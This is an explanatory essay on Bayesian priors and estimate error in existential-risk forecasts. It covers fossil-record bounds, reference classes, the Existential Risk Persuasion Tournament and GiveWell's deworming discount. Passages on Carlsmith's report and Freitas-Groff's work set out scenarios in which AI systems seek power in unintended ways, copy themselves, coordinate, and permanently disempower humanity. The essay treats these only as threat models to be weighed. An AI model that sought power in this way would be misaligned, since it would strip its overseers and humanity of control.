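If the extinction risk had been one in 14,000 a year, *Homo sapiens* would have had about a one in a million chance of surviving the 200,000 years it has, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten, so a lower risk is likely but not certain. The genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species, has survived for about two million years, so by the same one-in-ten standard the risk is likely below one in 870,000 a year.

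These limits have the same weakness as the one in Ord's book, since only survivors can look back. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this matters with a model in which people can examine their record only after some development, such as language or science, that arrives at a random time. If extinction usually came within 1,000 years and science usually took a million, the few lineages that reached science would have done so very early, typically after about 1,000 years, and would look back on a short history. In this model, survivorship bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two. The record would be worthless only if science always took about 200,000 years and could not have come sooner. They consider this implausible, because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread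 in Europe and western Asia.

Extinction rates in other species provide a check that depends much less on humans having been lucky. The highest fossil-based estimate for mammals in the paper is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a background rate of two extinctions per 10,000 vertebrate species per century, and *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* gives about one extinction per species per million years. These rates are close together, at about 0.018%, 0.02% and 0.01% per century respectively.

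| Record | Chance of extinction per century |
|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, near-certain limit | below 1 in 140 |
| *Homo sapiens*, likely limit | below 1 in 870 |
| Genus *Homo*, likely limit | below 1 in 8,700 |
| Vertebrate species | about 1 in 5,000 |
| Mammal species, highest fossil estimate | about 1 in 5,600 |
| Species in the fossil record generally | about 1 in 10,000 |

Humans may be less likely to go extinct than a typical mammal species, since they are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything. A prior of about one in 10,000 per century for all natural causes combined therefore seems reasonable, and the prior for any single cause should be lower. The prior in the shrinkage example had a mean of about one in 7,000, which would be high for a single natural hazard.

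The limits apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times the upper limit they set, with near certainty, on the annual risk from natural causes. Kennedy's odds were a guess and the one in a thousand is an assumption, but we can't use the fossil record to correct either.

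Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for only 81 years. By the same formula, if the yearly risk of extinction were about 2.8 percent, the chance of surviving that long would be one in ten. The chance of extinction within a century would be 94 percent. At the one-in-ten level, the nuclear record therefore excludes only yearly risks above 2.8 percent, and a technology that nobody has built yet has no record.

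Modern life has also changed some natural hazards. An infection that once would have died out in one valley can now spread by air travel. Someone who puts the extinction risk from natural disease above one in 1,000 a year has to believe that modern conditions have multiplied it by at least 14, or by 870 if the likely limit for the genus *Homo* is right. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, report a similar caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum, who thinks the limit leaves out how natural threats interact with the weak points of modern civilisation.

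### Disease as a cause of extinction

Infectious disease has rarely driven a species extinct. It contributed to 3.7 percent of known extinctions between 1500 and 2008, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, a critique of Ord's pandemic estimates, notes one confirmed case among mammals, a rat on Christmas Island. A pathogen that kills most of its hosts tends to run out of hosts to infect. The exceptions are mostly pathogens that can survive long outside a host, or that live in a common species and spill over into a rarer one.

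Multiplying the 3.7 percent by the highest rate for mammals gives about one in 150,000 per century. The figure is rough because the two numbers come from different periods and different sets of species. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is one in 30, or 5,000 times higher. Someone who starts from the record of natural disease would need very strong reasons to accept an estimate that high.

There are some reasons to make a prior based on natural pandemics somewhat less sceptical. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population, but the diseases that European colonists carried to the Americas, which were new to the indigenous population, killed about 90 percent of it, by one estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images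 of those in all existing life. Such bacteria might evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. The record of natural disease can't provide a rate for them, because natural selection could not have produced them.

### Failed predictions of doom

People have often predicted the end of the world, and all of them have been wrong so far. In the comments on *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, Garfinkel gives the example of overpopulation, which many serious people in the 1960s and 1970s saw as a threat to humanity's survival. Garfinkel thinks that someone who had just heard of *The Population Bomb*, the best-known book on the subject, could reasonably have given a 10 percent chance that overpopulation was a major danger, though it turned out not to be.

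This record is weaker evidence than it looks. If a prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it, so the predictions that people can look back on must be false. Failed predictions of lesser disasters are more informative, because if a famine had killed a large part of humanity in the 1970s, survivors could have recorded that the warnings were right.

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, turned this kind of record into a number by listing past inventions that might have seemed threatening and counting how many had caused human extinction. The answer was none, and a simple proportion would give a risk of zero. The paper instead used a standard statistical prior, called Beta(0.5, 0.5), which gives an average risk of 50 percent before any inventions have been counted. After n harmless inventions the estimate becomes:

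risk from the next invention = 0.5 / (n + 1)

Seven harmless inventions would lower the estimate to 6.25 percent, and 81 would lower it to 0.61 percent. Freitas-Groff's own results ranged from 0.61 to 6.33 percent, depending on whether the count covered single inventions or broad categories.

The result depends heavily on the prior. If the prior had the same weight but an average of 1 percent instead of 50, the 81 inventions would lower the estimate to about one in 8,200. The record alone isn't enough to show which prior is better. If every threatening invention had a 1 percent chance of ending humanity, a run of 81 without a disaster would still happen 44 percent of the time.

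*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* argues that a technology's novelty alone should not raise a prior very far, since people have developed many technologies and none has killed 1 percent of humanity within a decade. It recommends looking for features that a new technology shares with past causes of catastrophe. These causes include organisms that copy themselves in places with no defences against them, and groups of people who coordinate to seize land or power. Engineered pathogens share the first feature, and the paper suggests AI could have both, because software can copy itself and developers can train AI systems to coordinate. These similarities are a reason to class AI as more dangerous than most inventions, but they do not show how much more dangerous it is.

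### Competing reference classes

Freitas-Groff compared several reference classes for estimating the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people in all areas, causes human extinction within fifty years. The averages in the table give more weight to the cases Freitas-Groff considered most relevant.

| Reference class | Range | Weighted average |
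|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Harm from AI systems up to 2023, extrapolated | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Serious defects in cars, drugs and other products | near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Species wiped out by a more intelligent one | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |

The highest average, over a thousand times the lowest, comes from cases such as the large mammals that died out soon after humans reached their continents. Around a third of mammal species disappeared between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, compared with about 4 percent expected at the normal extinction rate, and humans were probably the main cause. The comparison with AI is apt if intelligence is what gives one species power over another. It is weaker if it matters that people are designing AI, since mammoths did not design the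 humans who hunted them.

Critics call this sort of dispute "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other's reference class with one of its own. Freitas-Groff accepts that the choice is partly subjective but thinks the exercise is still useful because it shows which comparison someone has to rely on to get a high or a low number. Combining the classes in different ways gave priors for extinction by 2070 ranging from one in 10,000 to one in six.

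Shrinkage reduces such a disagreement but does not remove it. Suppose two people hear the same argument for a 10 percent risk. One has a prior centred on 0.005 percent and the other on 6.7 percent, each with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. If the argument's error has the same standard deviation, their medians become about 0.2 percent and 8 percent, and the ratio between them falls from more than 1,000 to about 35. If the error's standard deviation is a factor of 100, the ratio falls only to about 300.

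We can sometimes show that a reference class is misleading. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* found 11 events since 1500 that had each killed at least 1 percent of humanity within a decade, so the chance of such an event was about 2 percent a year. Events that killed at least 10 percent were about a tenth as frequent. Extending this pattern to events that kill everyone gives a risk of 0.02 percent a year, or 2 percent per century. But if humanity had always faced that risk, its chance of surviving for 200,000 years would have been e⁻⁴⁰, which is practically zero. So either the pattern does not extend to extinction, or the risk has only recently become this high.

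All of these rates concern extinction, but an existential catastrophe can also leave people alive. Freitas-Groff's reference classes gave priors of 5 to 60 percent for the share of humanity's resources that AGI would come to control. Losing control of resources is not always a catastrophe, but a prior based only on extinct species would leave out the cases where it is.

### Thorstad on extraordinary claims

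Thorstad often cites the maxim, associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan, that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". When Pierson and Gibert asked what makes a claim extraordinary, Thorstad said it just means implausible, and admitted that people would not like this answer, because it brings the question back to priors.

Bayes' rule gives the maxim an exact meaning. Raising the probability of a claim from a prior of 1 percent to 10 percent takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11. Reaching 10 percent from a prior of one in 1,000 takes a ratio of 111, and from one in 100,000 a ratio of about 11,000. Thorstad and effective altruists can therefore agree about the evidence and still reach different conclusions because they start from different priors.

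Pierson objected that many true claims once sounded extraordinary. In 1750, hardly anyone would have believed that people would walk on the moon or wipe out smallpox. Thorstad agreed that some extraordinary claims are true, but asked how likely people are to recognise a true one, and how likely they are to mistake a false one for a true one. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio. Suppose that one extraordinary warning in 1,000 is true, and that careful people accept 90 percent of the true warnings and 5 percent of the false ones. Fewer than 2 percent of the warnings they accept will be true.

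Effective altruists can point out that they worried about pandemics before COVID-19, and about AI before most people did. Thorstad replied that they had warned of pandemics and AI systems that could end humanity, so COVID-19, which did not come close to that, should not count as a success. Their forerunners had also been wrong about nanotechnology. This is a fair way to judge the claim that humanity could end, although people who took the warnings seriously would still have been better prepared for COVID-19.

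Thorstad defended a low prior by pointing out that many species last for millions of years and that many of the proposed dangers have rarely, if ever, driven a species extinct. To cause human extinction, a disease would have to reach people in remote places and on nuclear submarines before anyone made a vaccine. When pressed for a number, Thorstad put the risk a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's one in six, or roughly one in 600, which is still well above the natural rate of extinction.

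### Regression to the inscrutable

Thorstad has also criticised what he calls "regression to the inscrutable". Researchers have studied asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war, and mostly concluded that these are unlikely to kill everyone. Effective altruists have then increasingly focused their concern on AI and engineered pandemics, which are much harder to study.

Whether this shift makes sense depends on what people know about the total risk. Suppose that five dangers each have an estimated 2 percent chance of ending humanity this century, for a total of about 10 percent. Researchers then show that three of them could not end humanity. If people had independent reason to believe that the total was 10 percent, the remaining two must account for all of it, and each rises to 5 percent. If the total was only the sum of five guesses, it falls to about 4 percent, and the remaining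 two stay at 2 percent each.

Gibert compared the problem to the preface paradox, in which an author believes every sentence in a book but admits in the preface that at least one must be wrong. Suppose a careful reader has checked 49 of a book's 50 sentences and found them true. If the reader knows that exactly one sentence is false, it has to be the fiftieth. If each sentence independently has a 2 percent chance of being false, the chance for the fiftieth is still 2 percent. Thorstad thinks existential risk is like the second case. Humanity will certainly end at some time, but not necessarily this century or from a cause on anyone's list.

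Independent evidence about the total is hard to find. The absence of any sign of alien civilisations might mean that most of them destroy themselves before they can spread through space, but it might also mean that life rarely begins. Pierson mentioned surveys in which ordinary Americans and Chinese people gave risks between one in 20 and one in seven. She also cited figures of one in 20 from experts and one in 100 from superforecasters, who have an excellent record on short-term questions. Thorstad answered that individual responses varied so widely that the averages meant little. The respondents had also presumably heard about the specific dangers on the list, so their answers are not clearly independent of it.

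Thorstad went further and said that estimates for the remaining dangers should also fall, because similar claims have kept failing. They should fall less if the failed claims already seemed unlikely. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that each serious warning has a 20 percent chance of being right and that no warning is ever right. A new warning then starts at 10 percent. If four warnings fail, the first view becomes less likely, because the chance of four failures in a row under that view was only 41 percent, and the estimate for a fifth warning drops to 5.8 percent. If each warning's chance under the first view were only 4 percent, the estimate would drop from 2 percent to 1.8 percent.

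The calculation also assumes that the warnings are alike. In Garfinkel's example of two slot machines, the player learns that the marked machine never pays but still gives the unmarked one a 10 percent chance. That is right if the machines are unrelated. If the same company made both, learning that one never pays should lower the player's estimate for the other. Nuclear winter and runaway AI work very differently, but the same community has often made the case for both and may have made similar mistakes.

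### Starting low and starting high

Garfinkel observes that people start with very different priors. Some people who are very worried about AI ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone, which makes sense only if the prior is high and evidence has to lower it. Others, including Garfinkel, start with a low prior and want reasons to raise their estimates. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* does not say which group is right, but it suggests that this difference explains much of the range in estimates of AI risk, since weak evidence cannot move anyone far from their prior.

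A reader questioned Garfinkel's suggestion that a danger might deserve 10 percent on first hearing. The reader expected to lower the estimate to 1 percent or less for about 99 out of every 100 ideas that sounded threatening at first. Even if the other one turned out to be certain doom, the starting estimate should be at most:

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.02

Garfinkel replied that he meant the 10 percent only for the few most plausible dangers, and that the prior for a worry such as the collapse of honeybee populations should usually be below 1 percent. Another reader thought that 50 percent might be reasonable for the danger from AI if someone already accepts that AI will become more powerful than humanity. These numbers can all be consistent because they apply to different classes of risk. The class of things that sound alarming is far larger than the class of technologies more powerful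 than their makers, and most of the argument is about whether AI belongs in the smaller class.

Richard Chappell has argued for giving some weight to several starting points instead of choosing one, because he is unsure which is best. They are the fact that humanity has never wiped itself out, the silence of the galaxy, the opinions of experts, and the arguments about each danger. This approach leads him to a best guess of 1 percent for the risk of existential catastrophe this century, within a range of roughly 0.1 to 5 percent. He calls these numbers made up and does not claim that he can defend them firmly.

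It is hard to get a much lower number this way. If someone gives 90 percent weight to an approach that puts the risk at one in 100,000, and 10 percent to one that puts it at 10 percent, the average is about 1 percent, almost all of it from the more worrying approach. To get below 0.1 percent, they must give that approach less than 1 percent weight, which means being more than 99 percent sure that it is wrong. In this sense a very low prior is a confident claim. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead making a similar point about the far future, that given how little anyone knows, it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years.

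Low probabilities are often reasonable. It isn't overconfident to think that a particular lottery ticket will lose, and a person who gave 10 percent weight to every alarming theory would soon assign doom a total probability above 100 percent. The weight Chappell gives to the worrying approaches needs a justification, as does the probability that an argument is sound in the flawed-argument formula. Thorstad has made a related complaint about people who defend bold claims about the future by asking only for a "nontrivial" probability.

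One test of a very low prior is to ask how often its holder should expect to be wrong. Someone who assigns a probability of one in 100,000 to each warning with similar support should expect about one in 100,000 such warnings to come true. That rate could be right, but there have been too few serious warnings to check it. Humans have survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, which can support a very low prior for those hazards. New technologies have no such record, so a very low prior for them has to rest on an argument about how hard humans are to kill.

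Thorstad and Chappell disagree less in practice than their arguments suggest. Thorstad's figure of roughly one in 600, or about 0.17 percent, lies inside Chappell's range. Chappell thinks a risk of this size justifies some spending on research and prevention, but far less than most of the world's resources. Both put the risk well below Ord's estimate.

### The most influential time in history

The lowest prior in these debates concerns a different claim, Parfit's belief that people now live at the "hinge of history", a dangerous period of a few centuries after which humanity could spread through the galaxy. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) defines the influence of a time as the expected good that someone can do by spending a given amount of resources then rather than investing them. Money that earns 5 percent a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200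 years, so people who want to help the far future should probably invest unless the present offers unusually good opportunities.

Two views might justify thinking that the present is the most influential time in history. One is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which the risk of extinction is unusually high but will later fall. The other is that some technology, probably AI, will soon let whoever controls it lock in their values for the rest of history. MacAskill thought both views had some merit but concluded that the present is probably not the most influential time.

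MacAskill's main argument used a rule called the self-sampling assumption, which tells people to reason as if they were random members of their reference class. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, illustrates the rule with a party at which the host secretly admires four of the 20 guests. A guest who knows only this should think there is a 20 percent chance of being one of the four. MacAskill supposed that a trillion trillion people are still to come. The chance of being among the million most influential would then be:

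1,000,000 / 1,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000 = 10⁻¹⁸

That is one in a million trillion. Evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 10¹⁸ to raise it to an even chance.

Mogensen replied that this calculation takes a vast future for granted, while Parfit's worry was that there might not be one. If people knew that a trillion trillion others were coming, they would have no reason to worry about extinction this century. If only the *expected* number of future people is vast, there can be a real chance of extinction, but the prior is no longer tiny, because the average of 1/N is not the same as 1 divided by the average of N.

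An early version of MacAskill's argument, the forum post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, shows the difference. As Mogensen quotes it, the post gave civilisation a 0.01 percent chance of lasting a trillion years. This makes an expected future of at least a million centuries, and the post took one in a million as the prior for this century being the most influential. Suppose that civilisation otherwise lasts only ten centuries. The prior should then be:

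0.9999 × 1/10 + 0.0001 × 1/10,000,000,000 ≈ 1/10

The chance of living in history's most important century comes mostly from the possibility that the future is short, even though the possibility of a long future accounts for most of history's average length. Mogensen made the same point about people. If there is a 10 percent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the prior for being among the million most influential people still to come is at least one in 77,000. That is 13 orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's figure.

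Counting only the people who have lived so far, and not those still to come, gives a less extreme probability. There have been about 100 billion of them, so under the self-sampling assumption the chance of being among the million most influential is at most one in 100,000. Mogensen thought this did little to help MacAskill. Anyone deciding whether to spend or invest needs to compare the present with the future, and MacAskill already believed that people today have more influence than anyone in the past.

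That belief was part of MacAskill's other argument, that influence has grown as people have learned more, and so will probably keep growing. A well-educated European in 1600 knew too little science to guess how to affect the distant future. Mogensen objected that MacAskill mostly compared the present with the past and did little to show that influence rose from one earlier period to the next. The claim that later people have more influence is also odd, since early people can affect later ones but not the other way round. MacAskill could make it only because the definition leaves out what early people achieve by investing.

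People can influence the future but not the past, which might also justify a different prior. If the most influential million people were certain to be among the first 200 billion, someone born among those 200 billion would have a one in 200,000 chance of being one of them, even with a trillion trillion people still to come. According to *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, MacAskill acknowledges in his footnotes that other priors would make the hypothesis more probable.

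MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion assumes that humanity survives, so it cannot serve as a sceptical prior for extinction this century. It counts more heavily against someone who is confident both that humanity will fill the galaxy and that a few people alive today will decide what happens there.

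## Measuring how weak the evidence is

Calculating a discount requires a number for the estimate's error as well as a prior. In the worked example, an argument for a 10 percent risk led to a mean of 2.7 percent when the error was half an order of magnitude, and to one in 1,900 when it was two orders of magnitude. Weather forecasters can find their typical error by comparing old forecasts with the weather that followed. Nobody can do this for human extinction, so people have looked for indirect signs of the error, such as how much forecasters disagree or how many untested steps an argument contains.

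### Disagreement between forecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters. Eighty-nine were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease, and 80 were superforecasters, whose track records covered events up to about two years ahead. The organisers paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the organisers wanted to know whether these skills could be an early sign of reliability.

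The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 20 percent for experts and 9 percent for superforecasters. Answers within each group differed by several orders of magnitude.

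A reader of the announcement compared the superforecasters' medians with Ord's estimates. Ord's figures should be somewhat higher, because they cover a full century and include catastrophes that leave survivors.

| Source of the risk | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Ord, existential risk in a century | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.1% | 1.4 |
| AI | 0.38% | 10% | 26 |
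| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 3.3% | 330 |

The close match on nuclear war in such a table is partly luck, so the gaps of about 0.1 factors of ten for nuclear war, 1.4 for AI and 2.5 for engineered pathogens can't be read directly as estimate error. The tournament's experts on nuclear war gave a median of 0.55 percent, more than seven times the superforecasters' figure. The institute described the two groups as most similar on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points, where the gap between two small numbers is always small.

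The confidence intervals in the results are even less suitable. As another reader pointed out, the superforecasters' 95 percent interval for total extinction risk describes what the typical superforecaster would answer. The top of that interval was only twice the bottom, which would suggest a very small error if it were read as uncertainty about the risk itself. Asking four times as many people would roughly halve the interval's width without adding any evidence about extinction.

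If participants had learned from each other, as the organisers hoped, the disagreement left at the end might have shown how much uncertainty remained after everyone had seen the same evidence. But few people changed their minds. Some participants blamed the format. One spent about 90 minutes on a first forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for comments, by which time the reasoning was hard to remember. Others thought written threads were a poor way to discuss such complicated subjects, or that team loyalty made people stubborn.

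*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests a less flattering explanation, that participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views and had little fear that events would soon prove them wrong. The lack of movement would then be less puzzling than if they had been carefully applying Bayes' rule to weak evidence about the future. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and they overestimated how worried other participants were.

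In the tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. This suggests that part of the disagreement came from general views about how dangerous the world is. A forecast depends partly on the forecaster's prior, so the spread of forecasts reflects both differences between priors and errors in reading the evidence.

Even among people who share a prior, the spread can be misleading. Suppose that many people hold the sceptical prior from the worked example and independently judge the same danger. If their judgments have an error of half a factor of ten, each person gives their own judgment 80 percent of the weight, and their final answers have a standard deviation of:

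0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 factors of ten

If the error is two factors of ten, each person gives their judgment only 20 percent of the weight:

0.2 × 2 = 0.4 factors of ten

The judgments disagree equally in both cases, but they are four times worse in the second. Weak evidence can produce agreement because it leaves everyone close to their prior.

Spread also doesn't measure errors that all forecasters share. If answering in percentages pushes everyone's estimates up, the forecasters will agree with each other as closely as before. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who stated the risk of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, gave answers about six orders of magnitude lower than people who used percentages. An institute staff member thought that the tournament's participants were probably less sensitive to the wording, since experts had mostly formed their views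 beforehand and superforecasters were used to probabilities. A critic replied that the effect could be much smaller than six orders of magnitude and still matter.

### Noise and shared bias

Thorstad uses a simple model to separate the errors that people share from the errors that they don't. He told Pierson and Gibert that a forecast depends on the truth, on random noise, and on the systematic biases of the forecaster or the forecaster's community. On a scale of factors of ten:

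forecast = truth + noise + bias

The noise averages zero, so it tends to cancel out when many people's forecasts are combined into an average, but a shared bias remains. The noise grows as the subject becomes harder to predict.

Suppose 80 people estimate a risk, and their average on the logarithmic scale is 10 percent. Each person's noise has a standard deviation of one factor of ten. If they share no bias, the standard error of the average is only 1/√80, or 0.11 factors of ten, and the prior from the worked example gives a posterior median of 8.9 percent. Now suppose the group may also share a bias in either direction, with the same standard deviation as the individual noise. The error of the average rises to about one factor of ten, and the posterior median falls to 0.1 percent. Someone who saw only the 80 answers could not tell these two cases apart.

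Thorstad thinks the truth has little influence on what people predict about the distant future, and that the right response to his own forecast would be to discount it almost completely. He expects people would instead take it as an expert's considered view, which is one reason he usually prefers not to forecast at all.

The wide scatter of existential risk estimates fits Thorstad's model, but it would also appear if some people were well informed and others were not. His evidence for a shared bias is that effective altruists have changed their minds together, by orders of magnitude, about what is most likely to kill everyone. People who read the same forums may well be persuading each other without new evidence. But they may also be responding to the same news, and a group that never changed its views would be no more trustworthy.

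Comparing the estimates of different communities gives a minimum for their bias. The median extinction estimates of the tournament's experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of six, so if both groups were estimating the same probability, at least one median was wrong by a factor of at least 2.4 (the square root of six). The groups also had different backgrounds, with about 42 percent of the experts having attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and one reader suspected that experts willing to spend months on such an unusual project were more open than most to unusual conclusions.

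None of this shows which group was closer to the truth. Thorstad distrusts superforecasters here because their record covers only short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had come due by mid-2025, so even short-term accuracy does not favour either group.

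If people knew the direction and size of a bias, they could subtract it. When they know neither, they have to treat it as part of the estimate error, and the minimum of 2.4 doesn't show how much larger that error might be.

### Counting untested steps

Another approach is to examine the argument behind an estimate instead of the forecasters. Each untested step is another place where the estimate could go wrong, so an estimate that relies on many untested steps should have a larger error than one that relies on few.

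Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out such a chain in unusual detail. The report, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives six premises about what will happen by 2070:

1. People will be able to build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use these systems.
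3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways that do great damage, of more than about a trillion dollars.
5. This will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. The loss of power will be an existential catastrophe.

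Carlsmith gave each of six premises a probability, assuming that all the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these probabilities gave about a 5 percent chance that all six were true. In May 2022, a little over a year later, Carlsmith raised this estimate to more than 10 percent.

A total of 5 percent requires an average of about 61 percent for each of the six premises, since 0.61⁶ is about 0.05. Raising the average to 68 percent roughly doubles the total. If each probability is typically off by a factor of 1.5 and the errors are independent, the total is typically off by a factor of about 2.7. If all six errors are in the same direction, because the author is too optimistic or too gloomy throughout, the factor is 1.5⁶, or about 11. Again, the shared part of the error matters most, and readers cannot see it in a list of premises.

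A common objection to this kind of calculation is that multiplying many cautious numbers biases the result downwards. People hesitate to give any debatable premise a probability close to 100 percent. If six premises each deserve 95 percent, the combined probability should be 74 percent, but someone who cautiously gives each one 85 percent gets only 38 percent. People also find it hard to keep assuming that the earlier premises are true when they judge the later ones. The probability of Carlsmith's fifth premise, for example, assumes that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, and someone who forgets this will probably give too low a number.

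A chain of premises also describes only one way for something to happen. Carlsmith said there were other versions of the worry about AI, and his 5 percent estimate does not include them.

The opposite bias is also possible. A story told in one piece may sound convincing because nobody has listed the ways it could fail, and splitting it into premises exposes them. In the report, Carlsmith warns about its subjective probabilities, imprecise premises and use of many steps, and includes an appendix on the problems with using many steps.

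The number of steps also depends on how an author divides the argument. Ord reached 10 percent for AI by multiplying two judgments, but his second, that humanity would lose control, covers much of the ground that Carlsmith divided among several premises. Having fewer steps is therefore no reason to trust Ord's estimate more. Testing a step helps more than merging it with another, but it may not help much. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly so that many readers could expect to see the premises confirmed or refuted. If events confirmed a premise with a probability of 61 percent, the total would rise from 5 to about 8 percent, but the typical error from the other five would still be a factor of 2.5.

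### GiveWell's discount for a single trial

GiveWell has quantified the weakness of evidence in its estimates for deworming, which means giving children drugs that kill parasitic worms. The treatment is cheap, and most of its estimated value comes from higher adult earnings found in a trial in Kenya. Researchers surveyed the participants about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment, and the combined results suggested that deworming had raised incomes by about 11 percent.

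GiveWell did not believe that deworming raised income as much as the trial had found. Evidence about health and other ways deworming might affect earnings suggested an effect of about 1 percent, which GiveWell used as its prior. Its "replicability adjustment" was 13 percent, meaning that it expected a perfect repeat of the trial under the same conditions to find 13 percent of the original effect, or an increase in income of about 1.4 percent.

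GiveWell's discount for deworming has changed over the years. GiveWell (2017), a post on its blog, reduced the estimate for deworming by a factor of about ten because worm infections were milder elsewhere, and by another factor of about ten out of "more subjective conservatism".

A GiveWell staff note from 2018, *Deworming replicability adjustment*, tried to replace this conservatism with a calculation. Pooled results at the time put the effect on income at about 14 percent, with a 90 percent range of 4.5 to 23 percent. The note set a prior using evidence about each of three ways deworming might raise earnings.

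| How deworming might raise income | Estimate after adjustment | Share of the trial's effect kept |
|---|---|---|
| Children gain weight | 0.54% | 4% |
| Children do better on cognitive tests | 2% | 14% |
| Children complete more schooling | 2.22% | 16% |

The shrinkage formula reproduces the middle row. Evidence about cognition gave a prior centred near zero with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, and the trial's error had a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. The trial therefore gets 13 percent of the weight, and the resulting estimate is about 2 percent.

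The note used 16 percent, the highest of the three figures, because deworming needs only one of these routes to work. It stated that the routes might interact, and that the calculation accounted for the trial's statistical precision but not its quality. Even in this relatively well-studied case, the discount ranged from a factor of 6 to a factor of 25 depending on the prior.

GiveWell later considered whether the benefits of deworming fade, in response to criticism from the Happier Lives Institute, another charity evaluator. It adjusted each survey separately. The effects on the logarithm of income were 0.234, 0.185 and 0.066. GiveWell discounted the larger effects more heavily, keeping 7 percent of the first, 8 percent of the second and 19 percent of the third, which left income gains of about 1.6, 1.5 and 1.3 percent.

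The right discount depends on how far the estimate lies from the prior, so GiveWell's factor of eight can't simply be applied to existential risk, even with some extra reduction because nobody has run a trial. On a logarithmic scale, GiveWell's answer lies about 15 percent of the way from its prior to the trial's result. If an argument for a 10 percent existential risk deserved the same weight against a prior of one in 100,000, the median would be about one in 25,000, which is 2,500 times lower than the argument's 10 percent.

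GiveWell also had a trial with many participants, and the differences between them show how much chance could have affected the result. An argument about future AI has no such sample, so a margin of error for Carlsmith's premises would have to come from another source.

A measured margin of error does not cover every mistake. GiveWell (2025) no longer considers deworming a high priority, partly because it lacks confidence that continued programmes are cost-effective. Its model had assumed that, without its funding, children would face the same risk of infection as before the programmes began. In Kenya, the infection rate for the most common worms had fallen from about 32 percent to 6 percent, so the model probably overestimated the value of continuing. The replicability adjustment could not have corrected this, because it applied only to the original trial's findings.

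Besides applying its numerical discount, GiveWell removed deworming from its list of top charities because it was more uncertain about deworming than about the others, according to Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*. The list required a high likelihood of significant impact, so a small chance of an enormous benefit was not enough.

### Guessing the size of the error

Christian Smith, who had been responsible for GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses, came to doubt that Bayesian corrections can work where data are scarce. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* explains why. Smith thought such a correction might be excellent for an organisation that has made many estimates and later measured the true values, because it can calculate both its prior and its typical error. Most charitable programmes have no such record, and new causes have had no chance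 to build one.

Smith borrowed the term "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman. It means replacing a hard problem with a simple method that depends on something nobody has. Here, the hard problem is deciding how much to trust an estimate, and the simple method requires knowing the estimate's typical error.

Smith imagined asking atheists for the probability that an all-powerful god exists, to show how little such numbers may mean. Some might say 10 percent, others 1 percent and others 0.001 percent, and few could explain why they had not chosen a number several times larger. Smith called these "hazy probabilities". His own first guess for the chance that people would learn to copy a whole brain onto a computer during his lifetime was one in 10,000. He then changed it to one in 100, and finally compromised on one in 1,000.

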